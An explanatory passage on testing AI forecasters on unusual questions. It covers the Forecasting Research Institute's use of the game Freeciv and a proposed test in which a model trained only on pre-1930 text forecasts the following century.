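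AI forecasters could improve the record for ordinary questions. Alexander reports that the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on these, and that researchers want to know how far this extends to more unusual questions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can replay the same game many times and change one decision, which nobody can do with history. But the game's rules list every technology a player can discover, so an AI could become excellent at forecasting Freeciv without ever having to allow for an invention that isn't on the list.

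Researchers could test for omissions more directly by training a model only on text written before, say, 1930 and asking it to list what might happen in the following century. Historians who had not seen the model's answers could then list what they thought mattered most in that century. The share of the historians' list that the model had named, even roughly, would measure what existing scores leave out. Researchers would have to keep all later text out of the training data and penalize long lists, since a long enough list will include most of the right answers by chance. Even a good result would cover only one century, during which people were still the inventors.
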